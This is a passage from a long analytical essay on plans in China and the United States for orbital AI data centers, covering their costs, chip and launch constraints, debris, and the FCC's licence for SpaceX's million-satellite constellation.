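The rocket maker i-Space (星际荣耀) acted on this reasoning in March 2026 by setting up a wholly owned subsidiary to build and run a computing constellation. In Liu Yihe's (刘怡鹤) *太空算力“星”途* (2026), i-Space vice president Xie Hongjun (谢红军) called rocket capacity the industry's biggest bottleneck and expense. Xie, who has an obvious interest in the outcome, expects computing in orbit to become cheaper to build than computing on the ground within five years, as reusable rockets come into regular use. He says savings on energy and cooling would then widen the gap. Song Zhengji (宋政吉), a researcher at a state spacecraft design institute, told Yang that computing in space now costs about ten times as much as on the ground, and that it may take another ten years for the costs to match.

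However, Chinese rocket companies will have plenty of customers for the next few years. Zhang Xiaodong (张晓东), chief designer of the reusable rocket Zhuque-3, told Zhou that China would need about 500 launches of medium and large rockets a year to put up its planned satellites. China made about 90 launches of all sizes in 2025. While that backlog lasts, another big customer would mostly add to it, although the promise of steady orders could persuade investors to pay for more factories and launch pads. The chain makes more sense for the 2030s, when companies may have finished launching their internet satellites and have rockets to spare.

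The last link in the chain has changed since July. After the November 27 meeting, *算力上天再进一步！* (Shanghai Securities News, 2026) gave the chain as "reusable rockets + computing constellation + AI applications". The change may only be a matter of wording, but AI would be a more promising source of money. Yang's 2025 article puts the world market for satellite data services at $5.25 billion in 2024 and forecasts $12.3 billion for 2032. A gigawatt of AI computing costs tens of billions of dollars even on the ground, and the owner has to replace much of it after several years. Orbital Chenguang would need a large share of the world satellite data market to pay for one such site from that business alone.

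### What would have to be true

On-orbit processing is worthwhile whenever a computer on a satellite costs less than the delays and lost data it prevents. A gigawatt site has to meet stiffer conditions, and outsiders will be able to check most of them by about 2030:

- **Scarcity on the ground.** Chinese companies delay or cancel AI data centers because they can't get enough electricity, land or water. This has not held them back much so far, since the country's AI computing capacity grew by 177% in the year to June 2026.
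- **Reusable rockets.** Chinese companies recover and refly rockets as a matter of routine, and customers pay much less per kilogram as a result. Zhuque-3 reached orbit on its first flight in December 2025, but the attempt to recover its first stage failed.
- **Equal cost.** By the end of the plan's second phase in 2030, a user pays no more for computing in orbit than on the ground, with launches, data links and replacements for failed satellites included and subsidies left out.
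- **Endurance.** Satellites run their chips at full power for around five years without losing much of their output to heat, radiation or worn solar panels.
- **Paying customers.** Companies that could use a data center on the ground choose one in orbit. Ding Botao (丁波涛) of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences told Liu that governments and public bodies pay for most uses of space computing today, such as disaster prevention and monitoring at sea.

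## The case against building them, or building them now

Sceptics mainly object to gigawatt data centers in orbit that would serve users on the ground. In *Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev (2026), a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, sees a case for running those users' jobs in orbit only if the jobs can wait and move little data, as with simulations and offline rendering. Hardly any sceptics object to satellites that process their own pictures, which RCR Wireless' *The data center in space is a gamble on five numbers* (2026) calls a bet that is already paying off.

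### What a data center spends its money on

The free electricity available in orbit would remove only a small part of the cost of AI computing. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates the cost of building a 400-megawatt data center and running it for three years, with Huawei's chips in China or Nvidia's in the United States.

| Item | China | Share | United States | Share |
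|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | $4.2 billion | 60% | $5.6 billion | 54% |
| Construction | $2.4 billion | 35% | $4 billion | 39% |
| Electricity | $350 million | 5% | just under $600 million | 6% |
| Staff | $33 million | 0.5% | $184 million | 2% |
| Water | $20,000 | almost nothing | $40,000 | almost nothing |

These figures, if anything, understate the chips' share of the cost, because they count the full cost of the building against three years of use. The water bill is tiny because ChinaTalk takes its figure from a Microsoft site that recirculates its cooling water. That suggests an owner short of water should change the cooling system before considering a data center in orbit.

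Other estimates are similar. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt American site costs $8.5 billion a year, with the price of buildings and servers spread over their working lives. Its inputs imply an electricity bill of about $590 million, or 7% of the total. The brokerage Bernstein gets a higher bill, $1.3 billion a year, because it assumes 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, nearly twice Epoch's price, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*.

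Counting only the electricity isn't quite fair, because an orbital data center would also do without the building, the grid connection and the cooling plant. Turyshev's comparison is better because it covers everything except the chips, which cost about the same wherever they run. In Forethought's model, a gigawatt data center on the American grid costs $37.6 billion over five years, including $25.6 billion for chips and other computing hardware. If satellites and rockets were free, moving to orbit would save the other $12 billion, about a third of the total.

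Space4Peace's *Why the economics of orbital AI are so brutal* cites a comparison from Google's own orbital project, Suncatcher: a kilowatt costs $570 to $3,000 a year on the ground and $14,700 from a Starlink satellite. SpaceX designed those satellites to carry internet traffic, so a satellite built for computing should cost less per kilowatt, but the gap is large. Turyshev estimates that building and launching the satellites would have to cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram in total. The list price for launch alone on SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket is about $3,360 per kilogram.

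When a chip fails in orbit, no technician can replace it, and its share of the solar panels and radiators goes to waste, whereas a data center on the ground can swap in a new chip and keep using the same building and power supply. Turyshev calculates that each unit of computing over a five-year mission costs 27% more if satellites fail at a rate of 10% a year than if none fail, and 58% more if they fail at 20% a year.

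Boston Consulting Group (BCG) seems to put even more weight on failures. It estimates that a megawatt of computing costs $660 to $750 million over 20 years in orbit and $230 to $300 million on the ground. GPUs make up about half of the orbital cost, which is more than the entire cost on the ground, so BCG must expect an orbital operator to buy far more chips, presumably to replace those lost with failed satellites. Launches make up about a fifth, so orbit would cost at least twice as much even if they were free. Forethought includes failures only in the cost of launch and other hardware, and assumes equal spending on chips in orbit and on the ground, which makes orbit look much better. The number of extra chips an orbital operator has to buy may therefore matter as much as the price of launches.

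The backers' best reply is still that power on the ground may be unavailable. If $25.6 billion of chips last five years, each year they wait for a grid connection wastes about $5 billion, so an owner might pay a large premium to get power sooner. This is a good argument in the United States, where Forethought describes connection queues that last for years. But the owner could also avoid the queue by building a site with its own solar panels, batteries and gas turbines, which Forethought estimates would cost between 2% less and 13% more than one on the grid. An orbital data center would have to cost less than such a site and be running sooner.

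### Power and chips in China

The reply is weaker in China, where chips are scarcer than power. In the Straits Times article *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, Yew and Wen (2026) single out electricity supply as China's advantage over the United States. China used more than 10 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, about 500 billion more than the year before. Even the highest forecast has data centers adding only about that much demand over five years.

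A study of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia gives an idea of how short of chips China is. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite photographs of the cooling units on and around the buildings to estimate how much heat each building could get rid of, and from that how much power its computers could use. Four buildings, three of them running, had enough cooling for AI chips, with room for 286 megawatts of computing between the four.

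Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were probably inside Horinger. Their central estimate is about 105,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, which together have the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, within a range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is probably among the largest AI data centers in China, but SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, has about 14 times the capacity of the central estimate and eight times that of the top of the range.

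US export controls are the main reason for the gap. They limit China's access to advanced chips and to the equipment and memory it needs to make its own. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's total output of computing power is about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's, and they think Huawei is unlikely to catch up. The Council on Foreign Relations, which favors keeping the controls, expects China's shortage to get worse as demand grows.

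Moving to orbit doesn't help with this, because an orbital data center needs the same chips. One center in the Beijing plan would use a million cards, about nine times as many as Horinger has now. That is more than the 907,000 910Cs that Cottier and Bye estimate Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. Huawei will make many more by 2035, but every data center on the ground will need them too.

Moving to orbit would probably make China's weaker chips a bigger disadvantage, since they need more power for the same work. ChinaTalk estimates that a 400-megawatt site could deliver about 248,000 PFLOPS with Nvidia's systems and 128,000 with Huawei's. On the ground, a Chinese operator can make up the difference by using more electricity, which is cheap. In orbit, the operator would have to launch about twice the area of solar panels and radiators to match Nvidia's systems.

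China's low construction costs also make it harder for orbital data centers to compete. Turyshev's ceiling of $250 to $1,000 per kilogram assumes that a ground data center costs $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, excluding chips, and Turyshev says to use local costs outside the United States. ChinaTalk puts the cost in China at about $6,000 per kilowatt. At Turyshev's 40 kilograms of satellite per kilowatt, that leaves about $150 per kilogram for the rocket and satellite together. Including five years of electricity at Chinese prices would raise that limit by perhaps $40 per kilogram.

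A backer could answer that the large site is not due until 2035, and that by then China may be short of power rather than chips. Another Epoch AI report partly supports this. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese factories start producing it. But it also expects Nvidia's lead in computing per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly three times to nine. For power to become the tighter limit in China, chips would have to become plentiful and power plant construction would have to slow. One of these could easily happen by 2035, but both together seem less likely.

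### Caution inside the Chinese industry

Some of the doubts come from people who work on space computing in China. In the article that gave the forecast of data centers' electricity use, Yang Jie also reported that several experts warned of problems with cost, cooling, networking and the business model that still lack satisfactory solutions. Ding Botao, the Shanghai researcher, thinks the business model is the hardest of these problems. He told Liu Yihe that space computing can't grow into large networks until it finds commercial uses that are frequent, valuable and easy to scale up.

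An unnamed industry figure cited in Yicai's report on the Hefei company Zhongke Xingyun said it was pointless to try to run a trillion-parameter model in space within three years. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and a trillion of them would fill about a terabyte of memory at one byte each. Eight of the larger AI chips can hold that, so someone could probably do it as a stunt. But according to the industry figure, it would be of no use until reusable rockets, laser links between satellites and power systems mature.

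Several listed companies that own shares in that firm, including Geovis (中科星图) with 13.33%, also warned investors that nobody had tested the core technologies in orbit on a large scale, that the business model was untested in the market, and that financing, engineering and costs could all go wrong. Companies routinely publish such warnings when they enter a new field, so I wouldn't read these as a sign of private doubt. Investors didn't seem to either, since Geovis shares rose by more than 15% in the five trading days after its notice.

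Liu Jie (刘杰), a vice president of the cloud company UCloud, gave Liu Yihe the industry's usual answer, that the question has changed from whether it can be done to how to do it more cheaply. The people Liu Yihe interviewed expected a lasting shortage of computing power and wanted to build somewhat ahead of demand.

They are probably right about demand. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing fourfold each year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Quartz (2026) suggests that cheaper models could shrink the need for computing, and cites DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that cost about $5.6 million to train, but so far the need has grown. Ding's question is harder to answer, because a general shortage of computing doesn't give anyone a reason to rent it in orbit.

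### Debris, crowding and the night sky

S&P Global's *New space economy drives orbital data center push* (2026) reports that the number of satellites has grown from 700 at the turn of the century to about 17,000, and cites a European Space Agency estimate that 54,000 objects larger than 10 centimeters are in orbit. S&P Global analyst Ellie Brown warns that collisions could create debris that causes more collisions, until whole bands of orbit are unusable. Orbital Chenguang has chosen an altitude of 700 to 800 kilometers, where the air is so thin that debris can stay in orbit for decades or longer. A dead Russian satellite hit and destroyed a working American one at about that height in 2009.

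Filings point to much more traffic. SpaceX has applied to launch a million data center satellites and Blue Origin 51,600, and early in 2026 China filed for orbits and frequencies for another 203,000 satellites of various kinds, a September column on DoNews reported. Johan Vermij, another S&P analyst, cautions that companies often file for far more satellites than they launch. Backers of large sites can also say that a few big, steerable spacecraft are easier to track than thousands of small ones, but big spacecraft are also easier to hit. Turyshev's one-megawatt design has about 8,000 square meters of panels and radiators, so a gigawatt would need about eight square kilometers. Steering would not protect them from fragments too small to track.

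Philip Johnston, who runs Starcloud, told Scientific American that satellites in this orbit would be visible at night only around dawn and dusk. The astronomer Samantha Lawler pointed out that some observers use those hours to search for near-Earth asteroids. She also worries about pollution from satellites burning up on re-entry. Brown adds that rockets release soot and nitrogen oxides that damage the ozone layer, which complicates the claim that orbital computing is clean. These problems probably won't stop the first large site, but they could limit the total number.

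### "Never" and "not before the 2030s"

Few of these critics think orbital data centers will never make sense. BCG comes closest on cost, because it expects computing in orbit to be about 1.5 times as expensive as on the ground in ten years, and still 1.1 times in its most optimistic case. Yet it also expects orbit to win 10% to 15% of the AI data center market by 2040, mostly with work that can tolerate a delay, such as translating documents in bulk. This forecast is odd because, although customers who don't mind waiting can use a computer in orbit, BCG gives no good reason why they would pay about 50% more to do so.

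Most of the others think it is too early. Nishball, Myana and Holbrook (2026), in *To Boldly Go*, a study for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimate that orbital data centers will cost the same as those on the ground in the late 2030s, with some projects viable sooner. The consultancy Bain & Company thinks orbital data centers could begin to scale in the early 2030s. Forethought doubts that they will provide a meaningful share of computing before 2030 but finds it credible that most new capacity could go to orbit in the following decade. Johnston, who has a commercial interest, says in an interview in Sequoia Capital's *Greetings, Earthlings* that he expects orbit to become the main place for AI computing within ten years.

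Forethought's forecast depends on Starship becoming cheap and reusable, and a Chinese company can't count on flying on an American rocket. The nearest Chinese equivalent, Long March 9, is unlikely to fly before 2030 to 2033, so the case against building now probably applies for several years longer in China.

This is less damaging to Orbital Chenguang than it sounds, because its plan doesn't start mass production until 2031 and test satellites are cheap next to a gigawatt site. Waiting would also keep engineers from learning how a radiator ages in orbit, since they have to fly one to find out. But the goal of matching the ground on cost by 2030 looks wrong. Even Forethought's optimistic timetable puts cost parity only around 2029 to 2031, and that assumes Starship and a comparison with American rather than Chinese costs.

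## The case that China and the United States are in a race

A government could pay for orbital data centers even if they lose money for years, much as the United States pays for GPS satellites that anyone can use for free. NSDPI doubts that computing in orbit will soon cost as little as computing on the ground, but thinks its strategic value may outweigh the difference. People who take this view often add that good orbits, radio frequencies and rocket launches are limited, so a country that waits until computing in orbit is profitable may find that a rival has taken the best of them. The strategic value would have to be large, since one cost model that NSDPI cites puts the price of a gigawatt in orbit, excluding chips, at about eight times the price on the ground.

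The most powerful American supporter of the race argument is Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses commercial satellites to use radio frequencies. When the FCC approved SpaceX's constellation in November 2026, Carr wrote that the constellation and its competitors would "extend America's lead" in AI, according to Smith's *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026). Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, had told the FCC that orbital data centers were "integral to economic competitiveness". *To ODC or not to ODC* (Shi and Christensen, 2026) reports this statement in an analysis for the Secure World Foundation, which promotes the safe use of space. Blue Origin was seeking a license at the time, so it had an incentive to present its plan as a national need.

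Chinese supporters use similar language. Chen Liguang, the Orbital Chenguang investor, spoke of a key national strategy, and Chen Yan, Song Wenbin and Zhang Ping put "Seizing Strategic High Ground" in the title of their study. Journalists also describe a race. *China launches space computing hub as SpaceX gears up for historic IPO* (Jiang, 2026) treated a new institute in Beijing as a sign that the technology race with the United States was "moving off-planet". *US-China space race expands from Moon landings to LEO satellite constellations* (Lee, 2026) listed space computing, lunar resources and military capabilities among the things the two countries now compete over.

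NSDPI argues mainly on security grounds. It believes China has made the Three-Body constellation part of its military and intelligence strategy, and that Chinese tracking and control stations in Africa, South America and elsewhere support the country's growing presence in orbit. It suggests that the United States use orbital computers to analyze images, classify signals and train cyber-defense models. Keeping such work physically apart from other networks could justify a higher price, but these tasks currently need far less than a gigawatt.

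NSDPI also finds that a constellation of small satellites is harder to attack than one large platform. An enemy can't destroy it with a single strike, and its operator can split a secret dataset among many satellites, so a breach of one reveals little. By that reasoning, Orbital Chenguang's 16 huge spacecraft would make a poor military asset. The Three-Body constellation would be a better one, and NSDPI considers its distributed design relevant to military use. However, most of the American companies have chosen distributed designs for commercial projects, so the design is weak evidence of what China intends.

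### What moving first would gain

Being early does help in securing radio frequencies. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates them, largely follows a first-come, first-served rule. Once a government has filed for a constellation, governments that file later must avoid interfering with it. The operator must then have a satellite working within seven years, 10% of the constellation within nine, half within twelve and all of it within fourteen. An operator that falls behind keeps a smaller claim. For example, a company that had filed for 100,000 satellites but had only 1,000 in orbit after nine years could still deploy up to 10,000.

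But orbital data centers need few frequencies of their own. Shi and Christensen note that the American applicants plan to send most of their data by laser to communications constellations such as Starlink. The ITU doesn't ration laser light, and the beams are so narrow that two operators rarely interfere. The scarce frequencies are the ones internet constellations use to reach the ground, and SpaceX already has a large lead there. A Chinese orbital data center would need its own relay satellites or help from a Chinese internet constellation.

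No agency assigns altitudes in low orbit, and Shi and Christensen warn that existing procedures may not handle physical crowding. Several companies want the same dawn-dusk orbit as Orbital Chenguang. Starcloud has applied for 600 to 850 kilometers and another American startup, Cowboy Space, for 700 to 1,000, while Google's design assumes about 650. At 750 kilometers, the orbit is a ring about 45,000 kilometers long, which could hold 4,500 satellites spaced 10 kilometers apart. Starcloud's planned 88,000 satellites would fill about twenty such rings. Latecomers could use other altitudes, or accept longer eclipses and carry bigger batteries, so crowding would raise their costs but not exclude them.

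Launch capacity hardly supports the case for a race, because the two countries don't share rockets. If Orbital Chenguang books a hundred Chinese launches, it will delay other Chinese satellites, which already face a long queue for rockets, but it won't reduce SpaceX's capacity.

A lead in satellites is also temporary. NSDPI expects operators to replace the chips in orbit every five or six years, so a computing satellite launched in 2030 would be near the end of its life when the Beijing site is due in 2035. Its builders would keep their experience and factories, which may be reason enough to start early with a steady series of test satellites, but it doesn't justify rushing to build a gigawatt of capacity.

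### The license for a million satellites

On November 25, 2026, the FCC authorized SpaceX to operate up to a million data center satellites, a constellation called Starmind, at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 kilometers. It was the first license of this kind for an American company. SpaceX had applied less than ten months earlier, on January 30, and the agency opened the application to comments on February 4 with a notice, *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The order granted the application in part and deferred it in part, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute Modules* (2026).

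The license gives SpaceX little radio spectrum. According to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*, the satellites are to communicate mainly by laser and may use two Ka-band frequency ranges only for backup and emergency control. SpaceX can't claim protection from other operators' interference, and it must stop transmitting immediately if it causes documented harmful interference. It must report twice a year how many satellites it has deployed and how many it has taken out of service.

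The FCC requires SpaceX to have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by November 2035, 500,000 by November 2038 and the rest by November 2040. These intervals match the ITU's and are more generous than the FCC's usual requirement of half a constellation within six years and all of it within nine. Musk's schedule is much faster. He plans a first launch in the third quarter of 2027 and mass deployment in 2029, Guo Ruidong (郭瑞东) reported for the Chinese site Phoenix Technology (凤凰网科技) in *中美太空算力竞赛打响* (2026).

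A million satellites is the maximum, and Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) notes that the authorization doesn't specify whether SpaceX has to launch them all. SpaceX once sought 42,000 satellites for Starlink and now has a little over 11,000 in orbit. ABI Research's *Number of Active Data Centers in Space* (2026) forecasts at most 18,600 active data center satellites by 2035 across all companies, with 1.54 gigawatts of effective power. If that is right, SpaceX will be more than 80% short at its 2035 deadline. A single gigawatt site like those Beijing plans would equal about two-thirds of the world's orbital computing, so Beijing's target date is ambitious.

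The rival satellite operators Amazon Leo and Viasat objected to the application, as did the American Astronomical Society. Concerns raised in the proceedings included interference, crowding and debris. The astronomers said they were "disheartened and dismayed" by the approval. Guo reports that they worry about the satellites' waste heat as well as their brightness, because a warm satellite glows at the infrared wavelengths that some telescopes observe. The FCC replied that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction. The society pointed out that no other American licensing agency can take those effects into account either.

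The FCC deferred the part of SpaceX's application that concerns dead satellites. At the lower altitudes, air resistance pulls a satellite down to burn up within a few years, but above about 600 kilometers this takes much longer. SpaceX asked to send some of its higher satellites into orbit around the Sun when they wear out, or to park them several hundred kilometers above their working altitude. The FCC didn't have enough information to tell whether this would comply with its rules, so SpaceX now needs a modified license before it deploys any satellite that it doesn't intend to bring down through the atmosphere.

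Even a reliable operator would leave a lot of debris at this scale. At the 99% disposal success rate that Shi and Christensen use as an example, a constellation of a million satellites would leave 10,000 dead ones in orbit. By comparison, there were only about 15,000 active satellites of all kinds in May 2026. Shi and Christensen had recommended that the FCC approve such constellations in phases and waive none of its rules.

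Gregory Radisic, a space lawyer at Bond University's Centre for Space, Data, and Cyber Law, told Newsweek that countries shouldn't make decisions with global consequences "through domestic licensing alone". Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the United States is responsible for what SpaceX does and must have due regard for other countries' interests. Radisic wants governments to coordinate through the ITU and the UN's committee on outer space. This is harder if China and the United States believe they are in a race, because each may suspect that the other will keep launching while they talk.

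### What American companies have in orbit

SpaceX has not launched a Starmind satellite yet. The first model, AI1, would be about 75 meters across with its panels open and would carry a version of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 AI chips. Its computers would draw 175 kilowatts on average and 250 at peak. Laser links of about 10 terabits a second would connect the satellites in clusters of ten.

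One AI1 would use about as much power as the entire first constellation in the Beijing plan, and about 5,700 of them would use a gigawatt. The 100,000 satellites that SpaceX is supposed to have by 2035 would use 17.5 gigawatts, more than all sixteen of Beijing's centers combined. AI1 is not yet in orbit, though Chenguang-1 is.

Google is further along, but on a smaller scale. Its Project Suncatcher, with the satellite imaging company Planet, is based on a design for 81 satellites flying close together. In October 2026, Google put a first prototype in orbit carrying its own AI chips, called TPUs. Guo reports that Google plans the first dedicated launch for early 2029 on the New Glenn rocket from Blue Origin, another American competitor.

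Blue Origin's constellation, Project Sunrise, exists only as an application for up to 51,600 satellites. Starcloud had one demonstration satellite in orbit by July 2026. It carries an Nvidia H100 chip, on which the company trained a small language model in late 2025. In January 2026, Axiom Space launched what the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, calls the company's first dedicated orbital data center nodes.

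More companies may follow. *Orbital data centres can complement terrestrial data centres* (Rousseau and Sherrington, 2026) lists other backers besides Musk and Bezos. Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, wants to launch data centers through the rocket company Relativity Space. OpenAI's Sam Altman has reportedly talked with another rocket maker, Stoke Space. The American side of the race therefore includes several companies competing with each other, and they would probably compete even if China had no plans.

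### China's filings and other constellations

The largest Chinese satellite numbers come from applications to the ITU in late December 2025 for two constellations, CTC-1 and CTC-2, of 96,714 satellites each. Together they make up about 95% of the roughly 203,000 satellites in a batch of Chinese filings that DoNews dated to early 2026. The applicant was a new radio spectrum institute, and nobody has shown a link between it and Orbital Chenguang. It also isn't clear that the satellites would be data centers.

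Under the ITU's rules, China would need a working satellite in each constellation by the end of 2032 and about 9,700 in each by the end of 2034. Because Chinese rockets are already in short supply, the filings are probably an attempt to hold a place in the queue, which costs little. SpaceX applied to the FCC a month later for five times as many satellites, but the timing doesn't show that either was responding to the other.

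The Three-Body constellation is further along. Its first 12 satellites were followed by one that shared Chenguang-1's rocket. In October 2026, ADA Space (国星宇航), a private company that works with Zhejiang Lab on the constellation, launched eight more as part of its own related program. The partners have spoken of 2,800 satellites in all. Wang Jian (王坚), who heads Zhejiang Lab, told Chinese state television in August that the goal for 2032 was 1,000 satellites with a total of 1,000 POPS.

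This is a modest target by American standards. Nvidia rates its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack at about 3,600 PFLOPS in 4-bit arithmetic, so a single AI1 could do more than Zhejiang Lab's thousand satellites combined. Even if Wang was counting in 16-bit arithmetic, a few dozen AI1s would be enough to match them.

Shanghai, like Beijing, has gigawatt-scale ambitions, according to Yu (2026) in *China's space-computing race moves beyond single satellites*. Xingshu Tiansuan, a Shanghai company, plans 150 satellites at first and perhaps 1,000 later, but had none in orbit by the end of July, according to newspace.im's *Space Data Center Constellations* (2026), a count of satellites planned and launched.

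*China unifies tech sector to build grid-free orbiting satellite AI data centers* (Morales, 2026) describes a "forced" alliance of chip and satellite makers, which China announced a week before Musk revealed AI1. The alliance may matter, but "unifies" seems too strong when Beijing, Shanghai, Zhejiang and Hefei are each backing a different project. Chinese cities often compete this way for new industries, and part of what looks from abroad like a race with the United States may be that competition.

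### Plans, satellites and money

At the end of July 2026, 13 projects around the world planned to launch a total of about 1.26 million satellites, by newspace.im's count. They had launched 13 satellites, 12 of them Chinese. The table below adds Orbital Chenguang and Google, which the count leaves out, and launches up to early December. A dash means that no figure or date is known for the project itself.

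| Project and sponsor | Planned size | Satellites in orbit | Money raised | Next dated milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starmind, SpaceX | up to 1,000,000 satellites | 0 | No separate figure; SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026 | First launch, third quarter of 2027 |
| Starcloud | 88,000 satellites | 1 (July count) | $170 million, then a $250 million extension | — |
| Project Sunrise, Blue Origin | 51,600 satellites | 0 (July count) | — | — |
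| Stampede, Cowboy Space | 20,000 satellites | 0 (July count) | — | — |
| Project Suncatcher, Google and Planet | 81 satellites in the published design | 1 prototype | — | Dedicated launch, first quarter of 2029 |
| Three-Body and related satellites, Zhejiang Lab and ADA Space | 2,800 satellites | at least 21 | — | 1,000 satellites by 2032 |
| Orbital Chenguang | 16 large spacecraft | 1 test satellite | Three share sales of undisclosed size; bank credit not included | Work on a second test satellite, 2027 |
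| Xingshu, Shanghai Xingshu Tiansuan | 150 satellites, later perhaps 1,000 | 0 (July count) | — | — |

China has launched more satellites, but American companies plan several hundred times as many as China does. Neither number is a good measure of progress, because most of the Chinese satellites are small and most of the American ones exist only in filings. The FCC has approved only one American application, SpaceX's, so Starcloud, Blue Origin and Cowboy Space don't have permission yet.

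The money is even harder to compare. Shi and Christensen cite $170 million for Starcloud and $8.4 billion for Orbital Chenguang, though they add that access to such sums may be only theoretical. The second figure is about fifty times the first, but Starcloud's investors have paid for shares, whereas the Chinese banks have said what they may lend. The only money known to have gone into the Beijing project is at least 140 million yuan (about $20 million), which the Astro-future Institute received from the city and Lenovo. That is about an eighth of Starcloud's $170 million, though Orbital Chenguang's three share sales must have narrowed the gap.

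Shareholders and banks also take different risks. An investor in startups like Starcloud can lose everything on nine companies out of ten and still do well if the tenth returns fifty times the investment. A bank that lends at 3.5% can earn only that interest, so it loses money if more than about one borrower in thirty repays nothing. Untested data centers in orbit are much riskier than that. Banks would therefore want a guarantee, collateral or a safer use for the money, unless officials pressed them to lend anyway.

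The Beijing city funds that bought shares in Orbital Chenguang in May 2026 took the same kind of risk as Starcloud's investors, and they can accept a loss for the sake of local industry. Shareholders of Zhongke Xingyun in Hefei have promised it 1.5 billion yuan (about $218 million) in registered capital, which Chinese law generally gives them up to five years to pay. Where the amounts are known, such investments are no larger than what an American startup can raise.

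SpaceX is unlike the other companies because it can pay for AI1 from its internet business and its sale of shares, and it builds its own rockets. But it has many other uses for the money, and by August its share price had fallen sharply from its peak. The FCC's license provides no funding and doesn't commit the American government to buying any computing in orbit. The government would probably order some if it came to believe that it must win this race at any price.

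### Is it a race or a sales pitch?

Companies in both countries benefit from talk of a race. Data Center Dynamics' *Orbital data centers? Or just distributed LEO compute?* describes "marketing pageantry" around new space ventures, but says strategic priorities may be creating real demand. SpaceX revealed AI1 in June 2026, the same month it sold shares to the public. A Chinese startup that wants land, orders or credit from a city government also has good reason to mention Elon Musk.

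Shi and Christensen found that SpaceX described its plans differently to regulators and investors. In their FCC applications, SpaceX and the other companies generally portray approval as urgent and ask for quick decisions for the sake of American competitiveness. In the prospectus for its share sale, SpaceX warned of "significant technical complexity and unproven technologies", doubts about commercial viability, and possible delays to Starship. These warnings deserve only moderate weight, since a prospectus, like the Geovis notice, routinely lists every risk. Still, if the technology is as immature as SpaceX told investors, the FCC could have spent another year on the debris plan without putting the United States at much of a disadvantage.

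The story of a race could still be true even though it helps to raise money. Google launched a test satellite, though it doesn't need outside investors to fund a few of them. Zhejiang Lab had 12 satellites in orbit eight months before SpaceX applied to launch a million. Engineers in both countries evidently think the technology is worth trying, and military planners would be careless to ignore it.

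A better objection is that the two countries are mostly trying to do different things. Guo argues that Chinese projects are, for now, mainly meant to process data from space rather than replace power-hungry data centers on the ground. The American companies want to move AI computing off the ground because of slow grid connections and local opposition. China can therefore start with a few thousand satellites without waiting for a rocket like Starship, which SpaceX's plan requires.

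Orbital Chenguang is the main exception, and Shanghai is another if its gigawatt plan is serious. Orbital Chenguang's later phases are much closer to the American plans than to the Three-Body constellation. Guo expects the two countries' approaches to converge if launches become cheap enough, and they would be competing to build the same thing only after that.

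## What Chinese ministries and five-year plans commit to

China's central government supports research on space computing, but its main national plans of 2026 don't commit it to building a data center in orbit. In January, CASC, the state-owned space contractor, promised to build something on a gigawatt scale, but later ministry statements don't repeat that promise. City and district governments have gone much further than the ministries.

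### How much force a Chinese plan has

The outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan, which the national legislature approved in March 2026, is the most authoritative of the year's texts. It follows recommendations from the Communist Party's Central Committee. According to the preamble in the full text posted by Hong Kong Polytechnic University, the outline is meant to explain national strategy, set the government's priorities and guide what companies and others do. Ministries cite it as the basis for more detailed plans for their own sectors.

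Even the five-year plan's outline is not a budget, and none of the 20 main targets is for computing capacity in the draft that NPC Observer (2026), a website about China's legislature, published before the vote. Eight of the targets are labeled "binding" (约束性), including those for carbon emissions and grain, and the other twelve are only "expected" (预期性). In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of comments by China specialists, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes that the five-year plans have "given up their planning aura in favor of high-level guidance".

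A firm commitment is still fairly easy to recognize. The outline calls for 500,000 base stations for 5G-A, an upgraded form of 5G, and the sector plan that MIIT published six months later repeats the number. Anyone can count the base stations in 2030, and the ministry will have to explain any shortfall. A funded project is an even firmer commitment, because it has a builder, a budget, a deadline and formal approval to start.

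A speech has much less force. Companies and local governments can learn from it what a ministry is likely to favor, but the ministry can favor something else in its next speech. A program announced by a state company falls somewhere between the two. CASC builds satellites and rockets, so it can start work without persuading anyone else, but it could hardly pay for a gigawatt in orbit without the government's approval and money.

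### From January to April

CASC presented its program at an industry conference in Shanghai on January 29. The national space agency and the commission that supervises the central government's companies guided the conference. According to Chinascope's *China Unveils “Space+” Future Industry Plans Under the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), which summarizes a Xinhua report, CASC's main projects for 2026 to 2030 include building "gigawatt-level space digital-intelligence infrastructure". CASC also holds the title of "chain leader" for commercial spacecraft, which makes it responsible for coordinating the industry's suppliers.

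CASC's plan is the closest thing to central backing for a gigawatt in orbit, but it falls well short of that. The same program includes asteroid mining and space tourism, and Chinascope gives no budget or number of satellites. CASC probably meant to start building a gigawatt by 2030 rather than finish it. Finishing by then would beat Orbital Chenguang's target by five years. Chinascope's summary doesn't mention the startup, and CASC and the startup could as easily become rivals as partners.

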